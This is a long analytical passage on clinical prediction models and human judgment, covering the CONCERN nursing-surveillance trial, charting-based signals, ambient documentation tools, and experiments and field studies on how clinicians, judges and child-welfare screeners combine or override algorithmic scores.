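The hazard ratio of 0.644 for death (confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778) means that patients in CONCERN units died at a rate 35.6% lower than patients in the other units, after adjustment for age, other illnesses, time in intensive care and a few other factors. NEJM Journal Watch gives the absolute risks as 0.55% and 0.95%, or one fewer death per 250 patients. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%. The researchers regard this as part of how the system works, since patients who get there sooner are more likely to survive. The difference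 in cardiac arrests could be due to chance.

This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the units that got the flags were chosen at random and were not simply better ones. The Danish trial that let nurses adjust an early warning score was larger and found no survival benefit. Unlike that system, CONCERN does not require nurses to declare their worry to anyone, which may help those who are afraid of raising a false alarm.

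The reduction of 35.6% still needs some caution. The table's five rows add up exactly to the number of patients in each group, so each patient is counted only once, under whatever happened first. The 446 deaths therefore exclude anyone who first had a cardiac arrest, sepsis or an unplanned transfer. If a patient was moved to intensive care after a red flag and died there, the trial counted a transfer and no death. The preprint gives no total for all deaths in hospital, and many could be missing. For example, if 15% of the 3,039 patients with sepsis later died, that would add about 456 deaths.

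Relabeling of this kind probably doesn't explain the whole result. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN units would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. They had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers. Using the adjusted ratios, both differences are roughly 100, so nearly all of the extra transferred patients would have had to die for the benefit to disappear. That is unlikely, but deaths among these patients could still account for some of the benefit.

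The exclusions raise a similar problem. The researchers left out patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the trial's events. A red flag might well prompt a doctor to ask a very ill patient about resuscitation. If the patient declined it, the order would remove that patient from the analysis, and the CONCERN units would appear to have fewer deaths even if no one had been saved.

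Patients also moved between units with and without flags. Each event counted toward the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. If staff treated a patient early because of a flag and the patient then moved to a usual-care unit, that patient would count as a usual-care patient from then on. This mixing usually makes an effect look smaller, but it can make it look larger if patients move because they are getting worse. The usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had 9, so the result also depends on how well the adjustment for intensive care worked.

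The preprint wrongly reports an 11.2% reduction in length of stay. The rate ratio beside it, 0.914, means a reduction of 8.6%, and the average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours also differ by 8.6%. Liu's summary of the *Nature Medicine* article gives the same mismatched figures, so the error seems to be in the published version too. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* correctly says that stays were more than half a day shorter. Albers told Casey that 12% more people left the hospital alive, but this can't be right, because more than 91% of the usual-care patients did so without any of the listed events. The figure probably comes from the unadjusted hazard ratio for discharge, 1.116, which means that patients went home sooner.

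### What the trial did not separate

The units that received CONCERN got the flags, a new display, and training with presentations, posters and pocket cards. The other units got none of these. Any of them could have made staff more alert to deterioration. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a 2026 review, describes surveillance in general as a process that runs from collecting data to treating the patient, and adds that its success may depend more on the whole process than on the accuracy of the algorithm.

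To find out whether nurses' charting made the difference, researchers would have to give the comparison units the same icon and training, but base the colors on vital signs instead. If the charting-based flags still saved more lives, the charting would explain the difference. The trial tested a more practical question, whether hospitals do better when the rest of the team can see that a nurse is probably worried. The nurse usually knows already, and CONCERN passes what she knows on to the doctor, who might otherwise find out much later.

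Rossetti, who led the trial, discloses in her slides that she is a named inventor on a US patent application related to the technology. The university offers the software for licensing on a Columbia Technology Ventures page, *Clinical decision support system using artificial intelligence*, which wrongly states that the trial reduced unplanned transfers to intensive care. Patent applications are common for university software, and this one is no evidence of bias in the results, but it is a reason to want a second trial by people who do not stand to gain from the outcome.

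### Charting and vital signs together

The trial could not show how much charting adds to vital signs, but Wan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CONCERN, tried to measure it in a study from May 2026. They used records of 63,285 intensive care admissions at 208 American hospitals. The patient died or had a cardiac arrest in 5.4% of these admissions. The researchers compared three models using data from 36 to 12 hours before the event or discharge. The first was MEWS, with its usual points for vital signs and level of consciousness. The second used only how often staff had recorded each type of observation, and the third combined the two.

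| Model | F-measure | Share of events caught | Share of alarms correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEWS | 0.16 | 24% | 12% | 0.67 |
| Charting frequency | 0.19 | 23% | 19% | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.25 | 28% | 26% | 0.71 |

The F-measure is the harmonic mean of the two middle columns, so it is high only when a model catches many events and raises few false alarms. (The paper's text swaps the F-measures of the first two models.) The frequency of staff measurements predicted events as well as the measured values did. The combined model did better than either, so each source had information the other lacked. About one in four of its alarms was correct, compared with one in eight for MEWS, but it missed 72% of the events.

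Some of the gain may come from how the researchers built the models. They fitted the combined model to the data, so each input got its most useful weight, while MEWS kept its standard points. A fairer comparison would have included a model fitted to the vital signs alone, but they did not build one. They also treated missing vital signs as normal, as nurses do when they add up the score by hand, but this wastes information. A modern model using the full series of vital signs would probably have beaten 0.67 without charting patterns.

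The researchers also used software to group similar charting sequences, to test whether charting had a characteristic rhythm before a patient deteriorated. The groups predicted deterioration very poorly, with an F-measure of 0.06. There may be no such rhythm in intensive care, or about one reading an hour may be too few to show it. The database had replaced clock times with minutes since admission, so nobody could check for readings at odd hours, one of CONCERN's main signals.

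### The objection that protocols explain the pattern

Sicker patients get more charting whether or not anyone has a hunch. Doctors order hourly checks for patients who worry them, some drugs require frequent blood pressure readings, and hospitals that use NEWS have a rule that patients with higher scores are checked more often. A model that counts readings may therefore be learning about vital signs indirectly. If a patient's score rises in the morning and staff follow the rule, the extra readings that afternoon reflect the score rather than anything the nurse noticed herself.

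The intensive care data fit this objection rather well. Patients who went on to die or have a cardiac arrest had about 35 blood pressure readings on average, compared with 22 for the others. They also had more medication orders, which come from doctors. But both groups averaged 1.3 notes, the entries over which staff usually have the most discretion. *A Holistic Nursing Surveillance Decision Support System for Postoperative Pulmonary Complications*, an April 2026 study of surgical patients, reports a related weakness in its measures of nurses' surveillance, which may partly reflect how a hospital documents care and not only how ill the patient is.

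CONCERN is less exposed to the objection because it looks for charting beyond what is routine. A comment on a reading, a withheld drug or a check at an unusual hour is harder to explain by protocol than a high total. If extra readings merely followed a high NEWS score, a red flag should also have added little to a statistical model that already included NEWS, but in the 2021 result it added a lot. A doctor's order for extra checks could still have caused some of the flags, in which case the private information would be the doctor's. Separating the doctor's information from the nurses' would take a model that included how many checks had been ordered for each patient and counted only the readings above that number.

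The reason a sick patient has more entries in the chart matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what the model would miss if the nurse stopped looking, though it matters little to a hospital that just wants good predictions.

### Models that use suspicion unannounced

CONCERN's developers say openly that it depends on nurses' behavior. Many other models also depend on clinicians' behavior, because nobody removed it from the data. *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 types of laboratory test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether a patient had the test was associated with survival over the next three years. For 118 of the 174 tests whose timing and results could be compared, when and how often clinicians ordered the test predicted survival better than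 the result did.

The time of a test gives a model a hint of what a doctor or nurse saw. Most developers do not intend to use this hint, but any flexible model will learn to use it, and the resulting accuracy will look like skill at reading blood tests.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a company that makes electronic records, on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis. But doctors often order a blood culture or give antibiotics or fluids before a patient meets those criteria. For predictions made before any of these steps, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

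The model could recognize patients whom doctors were already treating for sepsis, but it did not help with the others. The doctors already had nearly all the information it provided. A hospital that judged the model on all its predictions would have bought a system whose warnings came after doctors had already recognized the danger. In studies that compare models with clinicians, part of a model's score may likewise come from the work of the clinicians it appears to match.

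CONCERN overlaps heavily with what the nurse already knows and much less with what a doctor in another part of the hospital knows. Its developers therefore show the flag to the whole team, and it could be useful even if nurses never learned anything new from it.

### Software that writes the chart

All of these signals exist because a person decided to measure or write something. Hospitals are now trying to relieve nurses of much of that work because charting takes up a large part of the shift. They use ambient tools that listen to the nurse and draft entries, bedside monitors that send readings straight to the record, and macros that fill in many fields with one click.

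Ambient tools for nurses spread quickly in 2026. In June, HIT Consultant (2026) reported that Ambience Healthcare had added flowsheet drafting to its hospital product. Mayo Clinic nurses helped design a tool that captures conversations between nurses and patients and files the relevant data in the right fields, according to HIMSS's *Ambient Nursing Documentation Tool Built for Nurses, By Nurses* (2026). HealthcareNOW Radio's *What 2 Million Flowsheet Rows Tell Us About Ambient Documentation for Nurses* describes a system that nurses have used to document two million flowsheet rows by voice. Hatfield (2026) lists the hoped-for benefits as less time in the record, shorter delays and more engaged patients. These trade reports and conference listings contain no controlled comparisons.

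The evidence on macros is stronger but narrow. *Improving Nurse Documentation Time via an Electronic Health Record Documentation Efficiency Tool* (2025) compared nurses' first and last shifts over a period when their health system encouraged macros. Nurses who used them more spent less time in flowsheets and in the record overall. The flowsheet savings occurred in medical-surgical, critical care and obstetric units, but not in emergency or rehabilitation units. The study did not examine whether the content or timing of the entries changed.

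None of these sources measures how the tools affect a model that relies on nurses' charting, and no published study appears to have done so. The worry that they will make its predictions less accurate is a reasonable inference from how such models work, but the effect could be large, small or even favorable.

### How the signal could fade

Streamed monitor data pose the simplest threat. If every patient's heart rate enters the record each minute, everyone has the same number of readings, and a reading at 3 a.m. no longer suggests that a nurse was worried. In 2021, Rossetti and colleagues predicted that streaming would reduce manual entries but that nurses would probably add more comments to highlight the readings that mattered, and they promised to adapt the model. Streaming reduces manual entries almost by definition, but whether comments increase depends on nurses continuing to type them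 when another tool can write for them.

Ambient tools could make those comments less informative. Suppose nurses add an optional comment for 60% of the patients who are about to deteriorate and for 10% of the others, which gives the comment a likelihood ratio of 6. Now suppose a tool drafts such a comment for 30% of the remaining patients in each group, regardless of how ill they are. Comments then appear for 72% of the patients who are about to deteriorate and 37% of the others, and the ratio falls to about 1.9. The nurses' judgment and comments haven't changed, but the model can't distinguish their comments from the software's.

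AI-drafted notes may also mention the same topics for every patient, which would weaken CONCERN's 21 inputs from the notes. Notes can become uniform without AI too. In *Analysis of nursing notes and mapping of nursing surveillance activities*, a Korean study of patients who had their gallbladders removed, most notes consisted of similar statements, with little free text about the individual patient. A tool that records conversations with patients will also miss some of the most useful remarks, because few nurses would tell a patient that he looks terrible.

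AI tools could also make nurses' worry easier to see in the record. Required charting is noise in Rossetti's scheme, so a macro that handles it could make the nurse's own entries easier to spot. Faster charting would help too, because a flag based on late entries comes late. Nurses in the simulation tests for CONCERN pointed out that they often enter data in batches, hours after the fact. This delay is probably worst when a patient is crashing, because speed matters most then and the nurse has the least time to type. If an ambient tool captured what she said to a colleague at that moment, a model could use her words directly and guess less from her behavior. Nurses could also state their worry outright, as they did on the Dutch and Mayo Clinic forms.

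Hospitals might not notice if the signal faded. CONCERN checks that each type of data arrives in its usual volume and emails the team if it does not. This should catch a sudden flood of monitor readings, but not comments that arrive in the usual numbers and reveal less about nurses' worry. The limits on each color could also hide the change, because about the same share of patients would still be yellow or red, though with less reason to flag them. Rossetti and colleagues warn that data exported for research may not show whether a nurse, a monitor or an ambient tool produced an entry. A developer who trained a new model on such data could not easily correct for differences between these sources.

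The most dangerous result would be a green flag on a patient whose nurse is worried. The trial's protocol mentions the risk that staff will overlook patients flagged green, and it relies on training to prevent this. Danish nurses found that a low score made doctors less willing to listen to them. A green flag could do the same, and doctors might give it more weight because they have learned that it reflects what nurses think.

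CONCERN's developers also considered that nurses might change their charting once they knew a model was using it. They planned to update the model every three months during the trial, but after an interim check at the first health system, they concluded that it needed no updates. They ran that check before tools that draft flowsheets were common. A hospital that introduces an ambient tool one ward at a time could repeat the check with little effort by running CONCERN on every ward with the flags hidden and comparing its accuracy before and after each ward switches over.

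## Experiments in which people know something the AI does not

CONCERN passes some of what nurses notice to a model. Most hospital AI instead gives its estimate to a clinician, who has to combine it with what she knows that the model does not. It is hard to judge from records of past decisions how well clinicians do this, because a doctor who made a bad decision may have lacked a fact or may have had it and misused it. In an experiment, researchers can tell which happened because they decide who sees what.

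### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Many radiologists work remotely and never meet the patient, so researchers can control nearly everything they know about a case. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, but the researchers separately varied whether the radiologists also saw the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results) and whether they saw predictions from an AI model, CheXpert. Each radiologist worked under all four combinations. CheXpert was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image, and the researchers told the radiologists this.

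For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of each of several abnormalities. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

Seeing the history reduced the average distance between a radiologist's probability and the standard by 4.0%. Seeing the AI's predictions made no detectable difference, with or without the history, even though CheXpert's AUROC of 0.85 was higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined CheXpert's predictions with the radiologists' own readings reached 0.88. The radiologists therefore had useful information that CheXpert lacked, and combining the two could improve accuracy, but the radiologists did not achieve that improvement themselves.

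The 4.0% improvement is small and may be slightly overstated. The five experts who set the standard had also read the history, which may partly explain why radiologists who saw it agreed with them more. The history was also private information only because this model did not receive it. It was all typed, and a current model could read it alongside the image. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tacit cues, but a good deal about how experts combine an AI's opinion with their own.

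### Underweighting and double counting

Seeing CheXpert's predictions made radiologists more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others, and these effects cancelled out on average. Radiologists came closer to the standard when CheXpert was almost certain that an abnormality was absent, but did worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure without them, and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that the abnormality was absent. People who use new information correctly do not become less accurate on average by receiving it, so the radiologists must have been using the predictions incorrectly.

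To find the mistakes, the researchers described each radiologist's final opinion with a formula:

final odds = (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^*b* × (radiologist's own odds)^*d*

Someone who weighs both correctly has *b* and *d* equal to 1. In the best-fitting version, *d* was 0.88 and *b* was only 0.26. When an AI prediction should have multiplied the odds of disease by 10, the radiologists multiplied them by about 1.8. Underweighting AI advice in this way loses some of the benefit of good advice, but it cannot explain why some readings got worse, because a person who discounts good advice still moves in the right direction.

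The harm came from correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's view as independent of one's own. Suppose that 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above the usual 10%, the AI's prediction seems to be further evidence of disease. If it were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by 3.9 (odds of 0.43 at 30%, divided by 0.11 at 10%). With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist multiplies her odds by about 1.4 and ends up at about 50%. But the AI's estimate was based on the same shadow and was lower than hers, so she should have lowered her own unless the history gave her another reason for concern. She has counted the shadow twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues have since modeled this error mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*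 (2026).

The radiologists' answers follow this pattern. When CheXpert gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, whereas correct use of both opinions would have lowered them. In 22.5% of the readings, treating the AI's opinion as independent of the radiologist's would shift the estimate in the wrong direction, and in those readings AI assistance made radiologists less accurate.

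These estimates are averages, and individual radiologists varied, with 48% improving with the AI's help. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. Martin (2026) reports in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* that radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more. This fits a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in which people underused AI advice, more because they overrated their own judgment than because they distrusted the AI. A separate experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found that people gave AI recommendations too little weight. Ward nurses may find it particularly hard to judge their own accuracy, because when staff treat a patient early, the nurse may never learn whether the worry was justified.

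Given these habits, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who has not seen its prediction.

### A photograph of the house

Other researchers have used house prices, because the true price is known and ordinary people have some feel for what houses sell for. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict prices from a table of facts about each house. Participants saw the model's prediction and gave their own, and some also saw a photograph of the house. The photograph is a reasonable stand-in for a look at the patient, because people can see what condition a house is in at a glance, without listing what they noticed.

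When people had the photograph, they and the model together were more accurate than either was alone, a result called complementarity. Hemmer and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The final answer for a house can match whichever estimate is closer to the truth, the person's or the model's, or it can be better than both, for example when one is too high and the other too low. The photograph increased the first kind of gain. To get that gain, a person has to recognize the houses where the photograph matters and leave the others to the model.

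### Averaging away a decisive fact

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they knew something the algorithm didn't. The researchers call this naive advice weighting. It led participants to follow the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, and it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

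The insulin example shows how much this can waste. Suppose a nurse has ten patients with identical records, all due insulin with lunch, and a model predicts that each will have a glucose of 130 mg/dL afterward. For the nine whose lunch has arrived, the model is exactly right, while the nurse's guesses are each 20 too high or too low. The nurse can see that the tenth has no lunch and correctly expects his glucose to fall to 50, below the usual cutoff of 70 for low glucose.

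| How the nurse combines the predictions | Average error | Prediction for the patient without lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 8 | 130 |
| Always averages the two equally | 13 | 90 |
| Always follows her own guess | 18 | 50 |
| Follows the model for nine, herself for the tenth | 0 | 50 |

A nurse who averages her own guess with the AI's prediction gets 90, which looks safe, so she gives the insulin even though she has seen the decisive fact. To get a prediction below 70, she would have to put more than three-quarters of the weight on her own guess for every patient, and her average error would then be above 15. No fixed weight does better than ignoring her own guess, which would also lead her to give the insulin. She does well only if she changes the weight from one patient to the next.

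Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two remedies. Telling participants which facts the algorithm used, without explaining how it used them, reduced error by 25%. In another experiment, encouraging participants to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only for their private information reduced error by 34%. In the insulin example, the nurse would ask only what she knows that is not in the record, and she would find nothing to add until the tenth patient's missing lunch. Asking this should also protect against correlation neglect, because it leaves out whatever the model has already seen. The drawback is that a clinician who reads the chart better than the model could not act on her own reading.

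*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar idea, which worked less well. In the experiment, 664 people priced 24 houses in Ames, Iowa, with help from a model that lacked some of the facts they could see. Some participants learned during practice that the model was missing information, and some also got a reminder at each house of what it was missing. Participants who saw the reminders were more likely to combine the model's price with their own judgment, but they were no more accurate. In every group, including the one without prompts, people using the model were more accurate than the model alone. Among participants with little experience of house prices, learning about the missing information only during practice, without the reminders, made predictions worse.

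The difference may have arisen because the reminders covered what the model was missing but not what to do about it. If participants responded by blending the two prices more often, they were doing roughly what Balakrishnan and colleagues warn against. The missing facts also varied in importance, and some participants may have adjusted their price for ones that hardly affect it.

Either remedy requires people to know what information the model receives, and outside the laboratory they often don't. Holstein and colleagues cite interviews in which child-welfare workers who screen calls were unsure what information their model had. Software could also combine the human and AI judgments. In *Combining Human and AI Strengths in Object Counting under Information Asymmetry*, Liu and Steyvers give people and an AI different information about the same objects and combine their counts according to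 how good each one's information is. On a ward, a nurse would then not have to weigh the model's judgment against her own, but she would have to express her worry as a number, and somebody would have to work out how much weight to give it for that patient.

### Clinicians who answer before seeing the AI

House buyers and online participants have less at stake than clinicians. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (October 2026), Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi examined seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. In three of the seven, the final answers were more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the AI's.

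The paper proves when this happens. It assumes that clinicians never change an answer the AI agrees with, so only disagreements matter. The final answers are then more accurate than the AI's if clinicians who keep their own answer are right more often than wrong. They are more accurate than the clinicians' first answers if those who switch to the AI's answer are right to switch more often than not. This follows almost directly from counting cases, but it identifies which cases to count. The last two columns of the table cover the cases where clinicians disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer.

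| Study | AI system | Clinicians first | AI alone | Final | Kept own answer, rightly | Kept own answer, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracing (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Spinal X-ray | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
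| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

In all four studies without complementarity, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But by their own counts, clinicians in those studies who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 86% of the time, while those who had been wrong when the AI was right switched only 34% of the time. This looks more like the radiologists' underweighting than excessive deference. Even if no clinician had given up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, the final answers in three of the four studies would still have been less accurate than the AI's. Committing to an answer first may have made the clinicians more stubborn, so they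 might have deferred more if they had seen the AI's answer at the start.

Five of the seven AI systems were simulated, so the researchers could choose which cases the AI got wrong and how easy its errors were to catch. The two real systems were no better than the clinicians, which made the AI easier to outperform. The largest gain, in the spinal X-ray study, comes from only 288 decisions. The paper describes seven orthopedists reading 12 images, which would account for only 84 of those decisions.

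The clinicians in these studies judged the same scans, heart tracings and videos as the AI, with no patient in front of them. They corrected the AI mostly because they had read this material differently. Better models could remove that advantage, as they could with the atelectasis X-rays.

### Language models and written cases

A nurse can tell a language model about the missing lunch, which she can't do with a risk score, and the model can then take it into account. She no longer has to weigh the fact herself, but she has to realize that it is worth mentioning. Groups are often bad at this. When each member knows something different, they tend to rely on what others can confirm and pay less attention to facts that only one person knows.

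In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues studied whether a generative AI member helps such teams. According to a University of Mannheim summary, they compared all-human teams, teams whose AI had all the relevant information, and teams whose AI had only part of it. The partly informed AI is closer to the situation on a hospital ward, where no system has all the information that staff have. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to generative AI. CheXpert gave radiologists only a probability, whereas a language model can list the findings behind its opinion. This might help a doctor notice that she has already taken those findings into account.

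Most head-to-head tests of AI and doctors use written cases instead. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study the company published in *Science* that month, in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the doctors, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%. These results are evidence against the idea that doctors' advantage lies in reasoning better from the same facts.

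Written cases cannot test whether a doctor would have noticed something that nobody wrote down. Asking questions is more realistic than reading a finished summary, but no question can recover a detail that the original doctors missed or left out. If a written case mentions that the patient looked gray, a clinician at the bedside has already noticed the color and decided that it mattered, and the AI benefits from both. In the earlier notation, these tests compare what doctors and AI can do with *X* and give the doctors no *Z*.

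A fairer test of what doctors add would put them at the bedside, give the model the patient's record, and have both make a prediction before treatment starts. The American study of sepsis in the emergency department came close to this, but its doctors outperformed a model far simpler than MAI-DxO, so it doesn't show whether doctors would outperform a current system.

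## What happens when staff overrule deployed systems or are bypassed by them

An override is a human decision that departs from a model's recommendation. In a hospital or a court, unlike in an experiment, it affects a real person and can get the employee who made it into trouble. The best measurements of what follows an override come from courts and child welfare, where agencies keep records of both the models' scores and the staff's decisions. Evidence from the bedside consists mostly of news reports and surveys, which can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

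### Judges who overrule a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A simple points system gave each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and another for the risk of missing court. It recommended jail for defendants with the highest arrest score, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else. Judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 54% of the cases where it recommended jail and 12% of those where it recommended release.

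A judge may overrule a score simply because she is more lenient or stricter than its designers. To account for this, the researchers compared each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how the 80% with the lowest scores would have behaved if released. Some of those defendants had been jailed instead, so their outcomes were missing, which is the selective-labels problem again. But cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from those judges' cases.

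About 90% of the judges did worse than the score. The other 10% did better, though that share could be anywhere from none to about 22%. On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges, with a range of about 41% to 97%, did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. Luck does not explain all the differences between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half.

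Private information seems to explain why some judges performed better, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers trained models to imitate the judges' decisions using only the facts that went into the score. The models of the better and worse judges performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed their models and the worse judges underperformed theirs, so the difference came from something outside those facts. Some gap was bound to appear because the researchers had sorted the judges by performance. They also set a low threshold for the better group, which included any judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the score was below 90%.

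The information behind the better judges' 1.5-point advantage over the score is mostly unknown. The written report on each defendant contained details that the score did not include, such as homelessness, a missing telephone number or an officer's warning about mental illness, but adding these to the imitation explained very little of the advantage. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the worse judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard a case in which a different defendant had committed a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate did not detectably change.

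These judges had far less to go on than a nurse does. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The study is therefore a poor test of tacit cues, but a good warning that freedom to use private information also adds a lot of noise to decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite two medical studies with contrasting results. In one, most of doctors' departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. In the other, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they had better information.

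Parole officers appear to have done better than the judges. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found that reoffending fell when officers overrode a risk score to supervise someone more closely. But closer supervision may reduce reoffending for almost anyone, so the result doesn't show that the officers could tell which parolees were dangerous. Similarly, if a visit from critical-care staff helps most patients a little, an unnecessary call to a rapid response team could look like good judgment.

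### Screeners who were shown the wrong score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model computes from county records. If the model puts a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, a worker can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen incorrect scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done in 11,802 cases.

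The workers took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases that should have carried the highest-risk flag, up from 58%. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the families they investigated in the first group went on to receive services, compared with 15% in the second. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases that carried the flag, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

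The workers still had the caller's account and the correct county records, and a worker who weighed these alongside the score would correct some of its errors without knowing they existed. The workers had also learned the job before the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired later would do as well.

The glitch did not affect families at random, which makes the result harder to interpret. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later analysis of the same county, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) compared cases with the same correct score. The odds of an investigation were 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. If workers had only corrected for the glitch, the odds would have been equal. The higher odds suggest that the affected families were at higher risk than even the correct score indicated. A false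 zero lowers the score most for a family with a long history, and a long history is also what a worker reading the file is most likely to notice.

Workers were also less successful when the error removed a rule as well as changing a number. When the highest-risk flag was missing by mistake, the odds of an investigation were about 20% lower, after adjusting for the correct score and other errors. Fogliato and colleagues describe a slight automation bias (a tendency to follow a system despite evidence that it is wrong) in cases where the supervisor rule applied.

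This is stronger evidence for human oversight than anything in the bail study, but the model was malfunctioning. The study shows that people with their own view of a case can limit the damage from bad inputs. Hospitals need the same protection when a model receives a heart rate of zero. The study does not show that the workers would have improved on a correctly computed score.

### Calls that do not wait for a nurse

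At 11 hospitals in New Jersey, the Epic Deterioration Index, an early warning score built into Epic's electronic records, recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. When a patient reaches the highest category, the software notifies the rapid response team without waiting for anyone on the ward to decide. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) describes an evaluation of the system in 23,132 high-risk patients, published in *NEJM AI* in July. After the hospitals introduced the system, deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Rapid response calls rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of stays, and transfers to intensive care did not increase.

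Death is a more reliable outcome here than intensive care transfer, but the comparison between patients before and after the change is weak. New staff, new treatments or a different mix of patients could also have lowered mortality. Calculated from the percentages, the odds of death fell by about 24%, but the reduction was 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, so the later patients were probably somewhat less ill. Adjustment removes only recorded differences. In a summary for doctors, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, Xi (2026) rightly calls the result an association.

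The hospitals also changed several things at once, training staff, adding alerts to the record and adjusting the timing of notifications during a pilot at one hospital. RWJBarnabas Health, which runs the hospitals, attributes the benefit to the combination of these measures. The study's senior author, an executive there, credits "the partnership around the algorithm".

Bedside judgment still had a role, probably a large one. The score's inputs include nursing assessments, so some of what nurses notice reaches the team through the software. If the study's high-risk patients were the ones who crossed the alert threshold, as seems likely, more than 60% of their stays involved no rapid response call, and somebody must have decided that those patients did not need one. When the team did come, its members examined the patient before choosing a treatment.

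The software called for help without waiting for a nurse to decide. Help is often delayed at that decision because some nurses fear the embarrassment of raising a false alarm, which an automatic call spares them. But an automatic call does nothing for a patient whose score is low and whose nurse is worried, so the result supports adding automatic calls to nurses' calls, not replacing them.

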